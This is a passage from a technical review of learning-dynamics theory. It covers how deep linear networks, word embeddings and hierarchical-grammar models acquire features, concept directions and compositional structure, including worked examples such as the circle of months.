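*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that has to list the properties of a living thing given its name. A small version has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Each item has its own input, and each property that applies to it is coded as 1.

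This table of 28 zeros and ones has four modes. One covers what all the items share, one separates animals from plants, and two separate the members of each pair. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting strength of 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Mode | Strength s | Passes to half strength, two layers | Passes to half strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 2.65 | 149 | 69 |
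| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 215 | 69 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 345 | 69 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 345 | 69 |

When the animal-plant distinction is half learned, the canary-salmon distinction is at only 7% of its final strength. A single-layer network learns all the distinctions at the same rate, so the order of learning depends on depth as well as on the data.

Between the two stages, the network has learned that the salmon is an animal and that some animals fly, but it does not yet distinguish the two animals. As a result, its output for "the salmon can fly" incorrectly rises to about 0.38 around pass 260, then falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. A researcher who examined only a checkpoint from this period might conclude that the network had a feature for flying animals, when it had not yet separated flying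 from being an animal.

For data generated by a branching tree, they derived the singular values and found that broader distinctions always have larger ones. They also calculated when a network fails to learn a category at all. Suppose that K_o of N_o items share K_f of N_f properties, which occur with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K_oK_f/√(N_oN_f)

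If the coherence C is at most 1, the network does not learn the category, because the category's pattern does not stand out from random variation. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, the network learns a category of 40 items and 40 properties, which has a coherence of 1.26, but not one of 20 items and 20 properties, which has a coherence of 0.32.

### What the exact solution leaves out

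For a linear network, the theory can be used to predict the answers to all four questions about a feature, from whether it forms to when, using only the data, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. These predictions are about directions in activation space. A mode has such a direction but no hidden unit of its own, because the hidden units of a linear network never need to specialise.

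The solution also assumes that the modes start out orthogonal in the hidden layer, which is only roughly true of random weights. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items whose 1,000 properties came from a five-level tree. The calculated curves were a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for networks with tanh units, though the researchers warned that the agreement with tanh networks probably depends on the problem. Real inputs are also correlated. In the published version of the study on semantic development, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) found that these correlations speed up learning if they line up with the distinctions that matter for the task and slow it down if they do not.

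The S-shaped curves are characteristic of rich training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to starting weights across the whole range from lazy to rich. They found that whether training is lazy or rich depends on the relative size of the weights in the two layers as well as their overall size.

### One concept in two contexts

A mode describes a pattern across the whole dataset. Interpretability researchers usually want something more specific, a direction for one concept that works whatever else is in the input. Yang, Saxe and Latham (July 2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the simplest case, with two shapes (square and circle) and two colours (red and blue). They take the average activation vector of each of the four classes and compute the shape direction twice:

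d_red = (red square) − (red circle)

d_blue = (blue square) − (blue circle)

They call the cosine of the angle between these two vectors "abstraction", a term from neuroscience. A value of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours. Disentanglement also requires separate directions for shape and colour, which this cosine does not measure.

Abstraction determines how well a probe transfers. If a researcher fits a shape probe to red objects and applies it to blue ones, its error rate is approximately

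Φ(−α|d_blue|/2σ)

where α is the abstraction, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue classes are 4σ apart, the probe errs on 2% of blue objects at α = 1, 5% at 0.82, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. If α is negative, it does worse than guessing.

### How data and labels set the final value

Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The four class averages can then be written as

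m + sS + cC + scI

The vector S is the part that depends only on shape, C the part that depends only on colour, and I the interaction, which depends on the combination. The two shape directions are 2(S + I) and 2(S − I), so only the interaction can make them differ. If S and I are at right angles, the abstraction is

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |I|²/|S|²

The same ratio can be computed for the raw inputs, where it is called ν_x, and for the target outputs, where it is called ν_y. Yang and colleagues prove that in a linear network with one hidden layer, ν ends up at the geometric mean of the two:

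final α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y))/(1 + √(ν_xν_y))

Suppose that ν_x = 0.5, which corresponds to an abstraction of only 0.33 in the raw inputs. If ν_y = 0.02, the square root is 0.1 and the final abstraction is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The researcher's choice of labels has a large effect, as the same inputs show with three ways of coding the answer:

| Target outputs | ν_y | Final abstraction |
|---|---|---|
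| One output for shape, one for colour | 0 | 1 |
| The same, plus a weak output for the combination | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| A separate output for each of the four classes | 1 | 0.17 |

Earlier theories predicted perfect abstraction at the end of training. The law reproduces that result for the first row and shows that it depends on clean labels or clean inputs. In next-word prediction, the target is a sample from a distribution, so ν_y may be far from zero.

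The proof's two main assumptions are that the data is balanced and symmetric enough for the four parts to be orthogonal, and that the output layer is always the best one for the current hidden layer.

### Why abstraction can rise and then fall

Each part of the representation grows at a rate that depends on the product of its strengths in the inputs and in the targets. In the example, this product is 100 times smaller for the interaction than for shape. Early growth is exponential, so shape becomes much stronger while the interaction barely changes, and abstraction approaches 1. Once the output layer can decode shape well, little error remains to drive further growth, and shape grows more slowly. Late in training, the strengths of shape and the interaction in the representation each grow as the square root of this product times time. The interaction then grows relative to shape until it is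 a tenth as strong.

The exact solution shows how slow the second phase is. With small starting weights, abstraction in the example rises from 0.33 to a peak of 0.998. It falls to 0.93 after 15 times as long as it took to reach the peak, and to 0.84 after 150 times as long. If the initial strengths are 100 times larger, the peak is only 0.90. The final value is 0.82 in both cases, since the data determine it. The fall can take longer than any practical training run, so a measured value near 1 does not show that the final value is high.

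The peak is also the least secure part of the theory. Yang and colleagues found that abstraction peaked in a small linear network with an optimal output layer. When they trained both layers at the same rate, abstraction followed a different course early on and came close to the first version only later. Assuming an optimal output layer thus works better for predicting where abstraction ends up than when it peaks in an ordinary run.

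Extra layers bring the representation closer to the targets. With L hidden layers, the last one ends up with

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

For ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.02, the final abstraction rises from 0.82 with one hidden layer to 0.91 with three and 0.94 with seven. Abstraction also increases from layer to layer within a network. But depth increases abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. With a separate output for each class, going from one hidden layer to three lowers the final abstraction from 0.17 to 0.09.

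### What activation functions change

Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide networks with one hidden layer and either of two activation functions. The first, erf, is an S-shaped function much like tanh. When its inputs stay in its nearly straight middle range and the penalty on the output weights is weak, the final abstraction is close to the linear value.

A ReLU network's final abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than a linear network's does. With perfectly clean labels (ν_y = 0), a linear network always ends at an abstraction of 1. A ReLU network does so only if ν_x is at most 1, that is, if the interaction in the raw inputs is no stronger than shape. At ν_x = 2.7 its final abstraction is 0.2. At ν_x = 6.5 it is −0.33, so a probe fitted to red objects would tend to mislabel blue ones. These values are for shape and colour of equal strength.

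For both functions, abstraction after the activation function equals the value before it times a factor between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues call this the attenuation law. Four hidden units show how it works. Before the activation function, they compute s + c, s − c, −s + c and −s − c:

| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
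| Blue square | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Shape direction in red | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (2, 0, −2, 0) |
| Shape direction in blue | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (0, 2, 0, −2) |

The two shape directions are identical before the ReLU and at right angles after it, so a shape probe fitted to red objects is then useless on blue ones. This case is extreme. In a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights of equal size on shape and colour, the abstraction falls only from 1 to about 0.47.

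### Tests during training and in finished models

The tests in networks that Yang and colleagues trained themselves used pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying backgrounds, sizes and orientations. They set ν_y by adding an output for the combination of shape and colour. Only the first two tests in this table follow networks through training:

| Network | When measured | Result |
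|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Every epoch | Abstraction did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1 |
| Small residual networks | Maximum during training | Larger starting weights gave a lower peak |
| Residual networks with 2 to 8 blocks | End of training | Deeper networks and later layers had higher abstraction |
| DINOv3, an image model | Finished model | Later layers had higher abstraction; removing an activation function raised it or left it unchanged |
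| Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google | Finished model | Removing an activation function raised it |

The trained networks differ from the solvable model in many ways. These results support the direction of each predicted effect, but they do not test the formula's numerical values. That test would require measuring ν_x and ν_y and comparing them with the final abstraction.

To test the attenuation law in large models, Yang and colleagues replaced the activation function with a straight line in one block at a time, left the weights unchanged, and measured that block's output. In DINOv3, the abstraction of shape improved or stayed the same at each of the 24 layers.

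The Gemma 4 experiment used 18 translation concepts, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish equivalent, with 80 word pairs for each. Abstraction here is the average cosine between the difference vectors of two word pairs. In the last layer it rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every concept. The average accuracy of a probe fitted to 40 pairs and tested on the other 40 rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy fell for only one concept.

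That average gain of 0.9 percentage points is less than one word per concept, since each test set contains 80 words. The one decline, from 85.0% to 83.8% for French and Spanish, is a single word. The consistent rise in abstraction is better evidence for the law than the change in accuracy. Making a block linear also changes how much it adds to the model's running activation vector, so attenuation may not be the only cause of these changes. Because both models had finished training, the experiment cannot show when their concept directions formed.

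### Units that respond in several contexts

The law of final abstraction describes directions and does not determine what single units detect. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied single units in ReLU networks on a task where the right answer depends on context. The input names an item and one of three contexts. Some outputs are the same in every context, and three other blocks of outputs are each needed in only one context. A tidy solution would give each context its own group of hidden units.

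Instead, the networks had one group of units that was active on every input and learned what the contexts had in common. Three other groups were each active in two of the three contexts, and no unit was specific to one context. Each group also produced some output that was wrong for the current context, and the other groups cancelled it. Neuroscientists call such responses to several variables mixed selectivity.

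To explain this, Jarvis and colleagues replaced the ReLU network with linear pathways that the input switches on and off. Each pathway again learns mode by mode, faster for modes with larger singular values. A pathway with fewer inputs or outputs cannot have a larger leading singular value, so they could rule out most alternatives as slower. For the final comparison, they simulated pathways active in one context and pathways active in two. Those active in two learned faster, and their loss matched that of the ReLU network throughout training. With four and five contexts, each group was active in all contexts but one.

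Learning speed also predicted which of two solutions networks would learn in a simpler task with four examples. A network could compute the answer from one input of size Δ or from the combination of two others. The calculation put the switch between these solutions at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. ReLU networks with 128 hidden units learned the faster solution, so below about 0.82 they used the combination even though the single input was enough.

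In the context task, the pathway description is less clearly a prediction made in advance, because someone has to propose the candidate pathways first. It is also useful only when a few pathways are enough. The experiments used small starting weights and no regularisation, so a penalty that favours specialised units might change the result. With a second hidden layer, units still responded in several contexts, but the timing varied between runs and the results matched the theory less closely.

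### Which outcome to expect

Mixed selectivity does not rule out a shared concept direction. For example, the unspecialised three-unit student mixed its features in every unit, but each feature still had a separate direction before the activation function.

The task's requirements do affect the directions. In the context task, the input lists the item and the context, so the difference between two items is the same vector in every context. This difference is still the same across contexts after the first layer of weights, so abstraction before the ReLU is exactly 1. A linear network would keep abstraction at 1 and could never change its answer about an item according to context. The ReLU has to break this alignment across contexts for the network to solve the task, and the resulting attenuation makes a probe less reliable.

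Concept directions should therefore be well aligned when the labels treat the concepts separately and the concepts interact only weakly in the inputs. When the answer depends on a combination of concepts, the directions should change with context, and the pressure to learn quickly favours units that several contexts share. Neither theory predicts one unit per concept. In the networks that Jarvis and colleagues studied, no unit is active only in the second context, but one group of units is inactive only in that context.

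Applying the final-value law to a language model would require ν_x and ν_y for each concept, and nobody has measured them. How often words occur together is easier to measure, and a theorist can also compute the modes of these co-occurrence statistics before training.

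## Word embeddings computed from corpus statistics

The worked examples of linear networks used small artificial datasets, such as a table of four living things. With word embeddings, the theory can be applied to real text. A word embedding gives each word one vector, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The networks that learn these vectors are simple enough that theorists can calculate the result of training from word counts.

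### From word pairs to a matrix

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, the best-known embedding method, in 2013. It adjusts each word's vector so that words found near each other in a text have a large inner product w_i·w_j and randomly paired words have a small one. A pair with inner product z adds log(1 + e^(−z)) to the loss if the two words occurred together, and log(1 + e^z) if they were paired at random. Differences between the trained vectors often encode relations, even though the training text has no concept labels. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so analogies can be completed by adding and subtracting vectors.

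Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with unlimited dimensions, the inner products would equal the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij/(P_i P_j)). In practice, embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate these values. Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation training finds.

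Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered that question for a simplified version of word2vec. The original trains two vectors per word, and they used only one. They also replaced the loss with a polynomial, log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8. This is accurate for small inner products (0.318 instead of 0.313 at z = 1) but not for large ones (0.69 instead of 0.02 at z = 4). Up to constants, one pair of words then contributes

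P_ij(z²/4 − z) + P_iP_j(z²/4 + z)

which is smallest when z equals

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

The matrix M is the normalised co-occurrence matrix. It measures how much more or less often two words occur together than they would by chance:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | M | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as frequent | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| Twice as frequent | 0.67 | 0.69 |
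| Equal to chance | 0 | 0 |
| Half as frequent | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Never together | −2 | −∞ |

The two measures are nearly equal except at the extremes. Mutual information has no lower limit, so a least-squares fit to it uses most of its capacity on word pairs that almost never occur together.

The last simplification is to weight the pairs so that an error counts the same for every pair. Apart from constants, the total loss is then the squared distance between the table of inner products and M.

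### One mode at a time

Like the input-output matrix of a linear network, M splits into modes:

M = λ_1 v_1v_1ᵀ + λ_2 v_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each eigenvector v_k, or mode, assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue λ_k measures its strength. The best d-dimensional embedding keeps the d modes with the largest eigenvalues, and word i has the coordinate √λ_k v_k(i) along mode k. The toy model of superposition without its ReLU also keeps the strongest modes at right angles and drops the rest.

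Karkada and colleagues also solved the training equations. From small random starting weights, the modes grow one after another, strongest first, along the S-shaped curves familiar from linear networks. Mode k reaches half its final strength at about

τ_k = (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k/s_k²)

where s_k² is its starting strength and time is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. The formula needs only the text's statistics and the training settings, so it predicts the directions, their order and their times in advance. For random starting weights, the derivation drops terms that become small without fully proving that they can be ignored.

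The test of the theory used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. For the simplified model, the calculated growth curves closely matched the shape and timing of those seen in training, even though the runs used finite learning rates, random batches and larger starting weights than the theory assumes. Word2vec itself went through a similar sequence, but its modes mixed somewhat, so the predicted times are less exact for it. Further tests showed that the polynomial hardly changes the growth curves, whereas the equal weighting of pairs produces the clean separation between modes.

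The finished embeddings can be compared on a standard test of analogies:

| Embeddings | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Leading modes of M, computed without training | 66.3% |
| Mutual information with negative values set to zero, leading modes | 50.6% |
| Mutual information, leading modes | 8.4% |

Rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, so the 200 coordinates of a trained embedding have no individual meaning. Finding the learned directions requires computing the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first component are personal names common in biographies, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third describe locations. The tenth component of the simplified model, which matches the eleventh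 of word2vec, collects words about warfare. The words closest to the hundredth component include "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon", which have no obvious connection. The theory also predicts these late directions, so a direction it predicts correctly may not be interpretable.

### Relations spread over several modes

A relation such as past tense usually spans several modes rather than having its own. Karkada and colleagues calculated difference vectors, such as went minus going, for about 30 word pairs in each of several relations. A few leading modes accounted for most of the average difference. For past tense, many of these modes concerned history or change over time. The other modes mostly added variation between pairs.

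As training adds modes, the shared part of the difference vectors first grows relative to this variation and then shrinks. Abstraction in linear networks can rise and fall similarly. Relations whose shared part peaked higher relative to the variation tended to give better analogies. Analogy accuracy can stay high after the peak because additional dimensions also move the wrong answers further away.

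A model in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) suggests one reason for the decline. Its words differ in d yes-or-no attributes, such as gender and royalty. Each attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly words that share it tend to appear together. In the simplest version, the mode for a single attribute has an eigenvalue proportional to s_k, and the mode for a combination of attributes has an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their strengths. A combination mode makes king minus queen differ from man minus woman, which is the same effect as the interaction between shape and colour.

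If three attributes have strengths 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the combination of the first two has strength 0.2, so the network learns it before the third attribute. If all three strengths were close to 0.1, every combination would have a strength of about 0.01 or less and would be learned last. Nearly perfect analogies therefore require attributes that are weak and similar in strength. They also require at most d + 1 dimensions, enough for one mode shared by all words and one for each of the d attributes.

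### Why the months form a circle

Other concepts, such as the months, form a cycle or a sequence. Josh Engels and colleagues had already found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this arrangement from a regularity in text. On Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. The entry in M for January and February is therefore about the same as the entry for November and December.

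In the block of M that covers the months, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave with a whole number of cycles per year returns the same wave, rescaled, because every month has the same pattern of neighbours. The modes are therefore sines and cosines, and month m has the coordinates

(a_1 cos(2πm/12), a_1 sin(2πm/12), a_2 cos(4πm/12), a_2 sin(4πm/12), …)

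up to a common scale. Modular addition produces the same Fourier features, but here they come from the statistics of text and not from an arithmetic task.

The amplitudes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. The measured decline is close to exponential, e^(−Δ/σ), with added contributions from the preceding and following years. If the interval Δ and the width σ are measured in half-years, the amplitudes for many evenly spaced dates are

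a_n = √(2σ/(1 + (πnσ)²))

For a width of three months, σ = 0.5 and (πσ)² = 2.47. The first amplitude is √(1/3.47) = 0.54 and the second is √(1/10.87) = 0.30. The exact formula for twelve months gives 0.55 and 0.32. The first pair of coordinates accounts for 56% of the variance of the month vectors and the second pair for 19%, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the circle into a saddle.

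Historical years do not wrap around as months do, so their waves have frequencies that are not whole numbers, and the years form an open curve rather than a closed loop. The theory predicts that plotting one coordinate against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path traced by two oscillations at right angles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found these curves in Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years disturb the symmetry.

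The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curved representation. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, so a successful linear probe is not evidence that the years lie along a line. For evenly spaced points on a cycle, the first frequency explains 61% of the variance in position and the first five together explain 89%. In embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, the fitting error fell at about the predicted rate as the number of components increased.

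### Comparison with language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues estimated the width σ from word counts and compared the calculated shapes with two sets of vectors, one from a 25,000-word Wikipedia vocabulary and the other from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Plots of the leading components and tables of inner products looked much alike for the theory and both sets of vectors. The relative amplitudes and the frequencies agreed, but the theory did not predict the overall scale well because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas about half of the real ones are negative.

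The Wikipedia embeddings come from the leading modes of M, which were computed without training a network. The comparison therefore tests the assumed symmetry but not the theory of training. The circles were already known, so the theory explains them in retrospect. The Lissajous curves are better evidence because the theory predicted them.

Language models can also use context to distinguish between a word's meanings, which a fixed embedding cannot do. The verb "may" pulls the vector for May away from the circle, so the researchers left May out when computing the components of the Wikipedia embeddings. In Gemma, when the prompt identified the word as a month, its representation moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. The theory does not cover this use of context.

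### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. To simulate deleting all such sentences, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which zeroes that block of M. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

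The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. In a model with N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to N, while the size of the change from erasing the 144 entries for the months stays fixed. Erasing them therefore hardly changes the leading modes when N is large. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, however, they could also fit the zeros in the erased entries.

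A smaller experiment supported this explanation. A matrix containing only the months and ten seasonal words produced the circle, but one containing the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. Someone using only the months' co-occurrences with each other in the altered matrix would wrongly predict that no circle forms, so predicting the feature requires statistics from the wider vocabulary.

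### Chords and stars

Shifts that move every month by the same number of places form a symmetry group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the result to other groups. If a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embedding's coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of coordinates that the transformations mix only among themselves. For shifts around a cycle, they are the sine and cosine pairs. On a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the predicted and actual month vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

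The second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same amount, and inverting it mirrors them, which swaps major and minor. A version of M that is exactly symmetric under both operations explained 82% of the variation in the real matrix, using 19 numbers instead of 300. The symmetry allows waves with one to five cycles per octave, and the strongest in Bach's music has five, so each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart therefore become neighbours, forming the circle of fifths.

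The corpus determines the strongest frequency, so it can be calculated before training. In modular addition with one-hot inputs, by contrast, random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. The average cosine similarity between the predicted chord positions and the embeddings was 0.98 in the leading plane, 0.94 in the second and 0.80 in the third. But Storan and colleagues estimated the amplitudes from the same matrix that produced the embeddings. In a stricter test, they applied the symmetry to statistics from only 12 chorales and predicted the embeddings computed from held-out chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Without the symmetry, they needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

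Their third example is stars and constellations, which Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found arranged on a sphere inside language models. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the modes are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three simplest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary over shorter distances. The leading components of Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and of four of the six other models examined followed this order. The three-dimensional subspace that best matched the true positions had an average cosine of 0.92 with them.

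The link to training text is weaker here. Four stargazing guides gave an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues had selected these guides from 24 astronomy books because their statistics already correlated with the angles. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation was close to zero. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would match the language model. A model of that size may well have been trained on that much, but nobody has measured these statistics in its training data.

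### From word pairs to next-word prediction

Word2vec learns from pairs of words, whereas a language model predicts the next word from everything before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses next-word prediction with a similar matrix, which has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. The average of each column is then subtracted from its entries.

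Unlike M, this matrix does not depend on how often a word follows a context. As training continues with the usual cross-entropy loss, the scores of words that never follow a context fall without limit relative to the scores of words that do. Differences in frequency affect only a finite part of the scores, so in the limit they no longer influence the directions of the vectors. The singular modes of the matrix then approximately determine how both words and contexts are arranged.

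Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived learning times only for a squared-error loss, which reduces the problem to the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved and lets them use the formula from that work. They then trained a two-layer transformer with cross-entropy on sentences about the properties of living things. By epoch 20 it distinguished animals from plants, and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned narrower groups, such as animals that live in water. This order, from broad to narrow, agrees with the theory, but the formula does not give the learning times for cross-entropy.

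Single modes were also harder to interpret than the early modes of word2vec. In 1,000-word vocabularies from children's stories and Wikipedia, most modes had no clear meaning. But sorting words by their signs on the first five to seven modes produced recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names and months. So a feature that a person would name can correspond to a combination of modes that the network learns at different times.

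The analysis treats each context's vector as freely adjustable and assumes at least as many dimensions as words. A transformer computes its context vectors with weights shared across all contexts, and it usually has far fewer dimensions than words. The theory of word2vec does not cover transformers either. Karkada and colleagues point out that next-word prediction replaces the table of word pairs with one that has an axis for every position in the context, and nobody has solved the training equations for such a table.

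Researchers have derived the circle of months for shallow embedding models and observed it in fully trained language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones, which suggests that the circle forms early in training. Nobody has derived the training step at which it appears.

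## Compositional structure in hierarchical and multi-concept data

Word embeddings record which words occur together, but words in sentences also form phrases, and phrases form larger phrases. To find out when networks learn and reuse these parts, theorists generate data from rules they choose, so they know the parts in advance.

### A grammar with synonyms

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial classification task. A class label expands into s high-level symbols, each of these expands into s symbols one level down, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of d = s^L symbols and must output the class. Each label or symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms, and no expansion belongs to more than one symbol. The expansion rules are drawn at random once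 and stay fixed for the whole task.

A small invented grammar has two classes, two levels, pairs of symbols (s = 2) and two synonyms for everything (m = 2):

Class 1 → AB or AC

Class 2 → BA or CB

A → xy or yz

B → xx or zy

C → yx or zz

The input xyzy belongs to class 1 because xy stands for A and zy stands for B. Replacing xy with its synonym yz leaves the class unchanged. The reusable parts are A, B and C. A network that has learned them responds the same way to xy and yz.

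The network never sees A, B or C, but the class labels reveal them. Among the 16 possible inputs, the share that belongs to class 1 depends on the second pair:

| Second pair | Hidden symbol | Share in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| xy or yz | A | 0% |
| xx or zy | B | 50% |
| yx or zz | C | 100% |

Synonymous pairs occur with each class in the same proportions because a pair is related to the class only through its hidden symbol. Counting how often each pair occurs with each label can therefore identify the synonyms.

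### How many examples the counting takes

These shares are noisy in a limited training set. A larger grammar built from pairs has three levels, eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms for each symbol (L = 3 and n_c = v = m = 8). It generates about 17 million different inputs.

For one class and one position, three successive choices among eight synonyms give m^L = 512 ways to arrive at a bottom-level pair. There are mv = 64 possible pairs, so each pair has eight ways on average, with a random variation of about √8. Pair frequencies within a class therefore differ by about 1/√8, or 35%, and these differences are the signal that separates one group of synonyms from another.

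A training set of P examples contains about P/(n_c m v) = P/512 examples with a given class and a given pair. A count of this size has a relative error of about 1/√(P/512). The error is as small as the signal when P/512 = 8, which gives P = 4,096. In general, the required number of examples is

P* = n_c m^L

The number of symbols v cancels out. For fixed m and s, P* grows only as a power of the input length d, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with d.

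Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks one layer deeper than the grammar and recorded the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of that of random guessing. The size of this set agreed with P* for grammars of different sizes, without any fitted constant. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the grammar.

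The formula also predicts when the parts form inside the network. To measure this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped pairs for their synonyms and recorded how much the activations changed. From the second layer on, the activations stopped changing under these swaps once the training set reached a size proportional to P*. Deeper layers also became insensitive to swaps of higher-level synonyms at about the same size.

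The prediction concerns the number of examples, not the training step. The counting argument is also not a full theory of training, because the paper derives its link to gradient descent only for a simplified network that takes one pair as input and is trained for one gradient step. Clustering that network's activations can find the synonyms with √n_c times fewer examples, so P* depends on the training method as well as the data.

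Compositional structure alone does not guarantee that deep networks can learn a task. A further experiment kept the grammar's hierarchy but chose rules under which no single pair carried any information about the class, a generalisation of the parity task. Deep networks stayed close to random guessing even when trained on more than 90% of all inputs, particularly with more than two symbols per level.

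### From labels to tokens

Language models and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, usually train without class labels. In the small grammar, another symbol, such as the last one, can take the place of the label. The input ends in z a quarter of the time if the first pair is xy or yz, half the time if it is xx or zy, and never if it is yx or zz, so synonyms again have identical statistics.

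*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyses networks trained to predict a masked or noised token. The network first groups synonyms using their correlations with visible tokens. It can then use these groups as context to learn the level above. The amount of data needed depends on the longest path through the tree between a group and the prediction target. With class labels, the lowest level is the hardest to learn because it is farthest from the label, which would explain why all levels appeared together in the classification experiments. When the targets are tokens, the theory predicts that networks learn the levels from the bottom up.

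Studies of transformers broadly support this order. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which transformers learned correlations at successively larger scales. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on four-token sequences from a related random grammar. The transformers learned dense grammars, in which most possible rules are in use, one level at a time. Training time grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V for these grammars, but only as √V for sparse ones. The paper derives both exponents for a linear model trained with Adam, so for transformers they predict how training time scales with V but not the step at which learning occurs.

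Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough estimate of P* for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives a P* between about 1,000 and 30,000, comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody measured the number of levels or synonyms in the photographs, and a fourth level would raise the upper estimate to about 500,000.

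*A theory of platonic representations in language models* reports that Cagnetta and colleagues used natural language in 2026 to test scaling laws derived from the model. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls with more data or a larger network, so this test does not show which parts a network has learned. The original model also gives every sentence the same tree, although Parley and colleagues have since extended it to trees that vary.

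### Hidden units that combine

Physicists had already studied when a network represents data as combinations of parts. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, considered a type of network that learns to generate data instead of labelling it. Its visible units v_i hold the data, such as black and white pixels, and weights w_ij connect them to hidden units h_j. Each joint state has an energy

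E = −Σ w_ij v_i h_j − Σ g_i v_i + Σ U(h_j)

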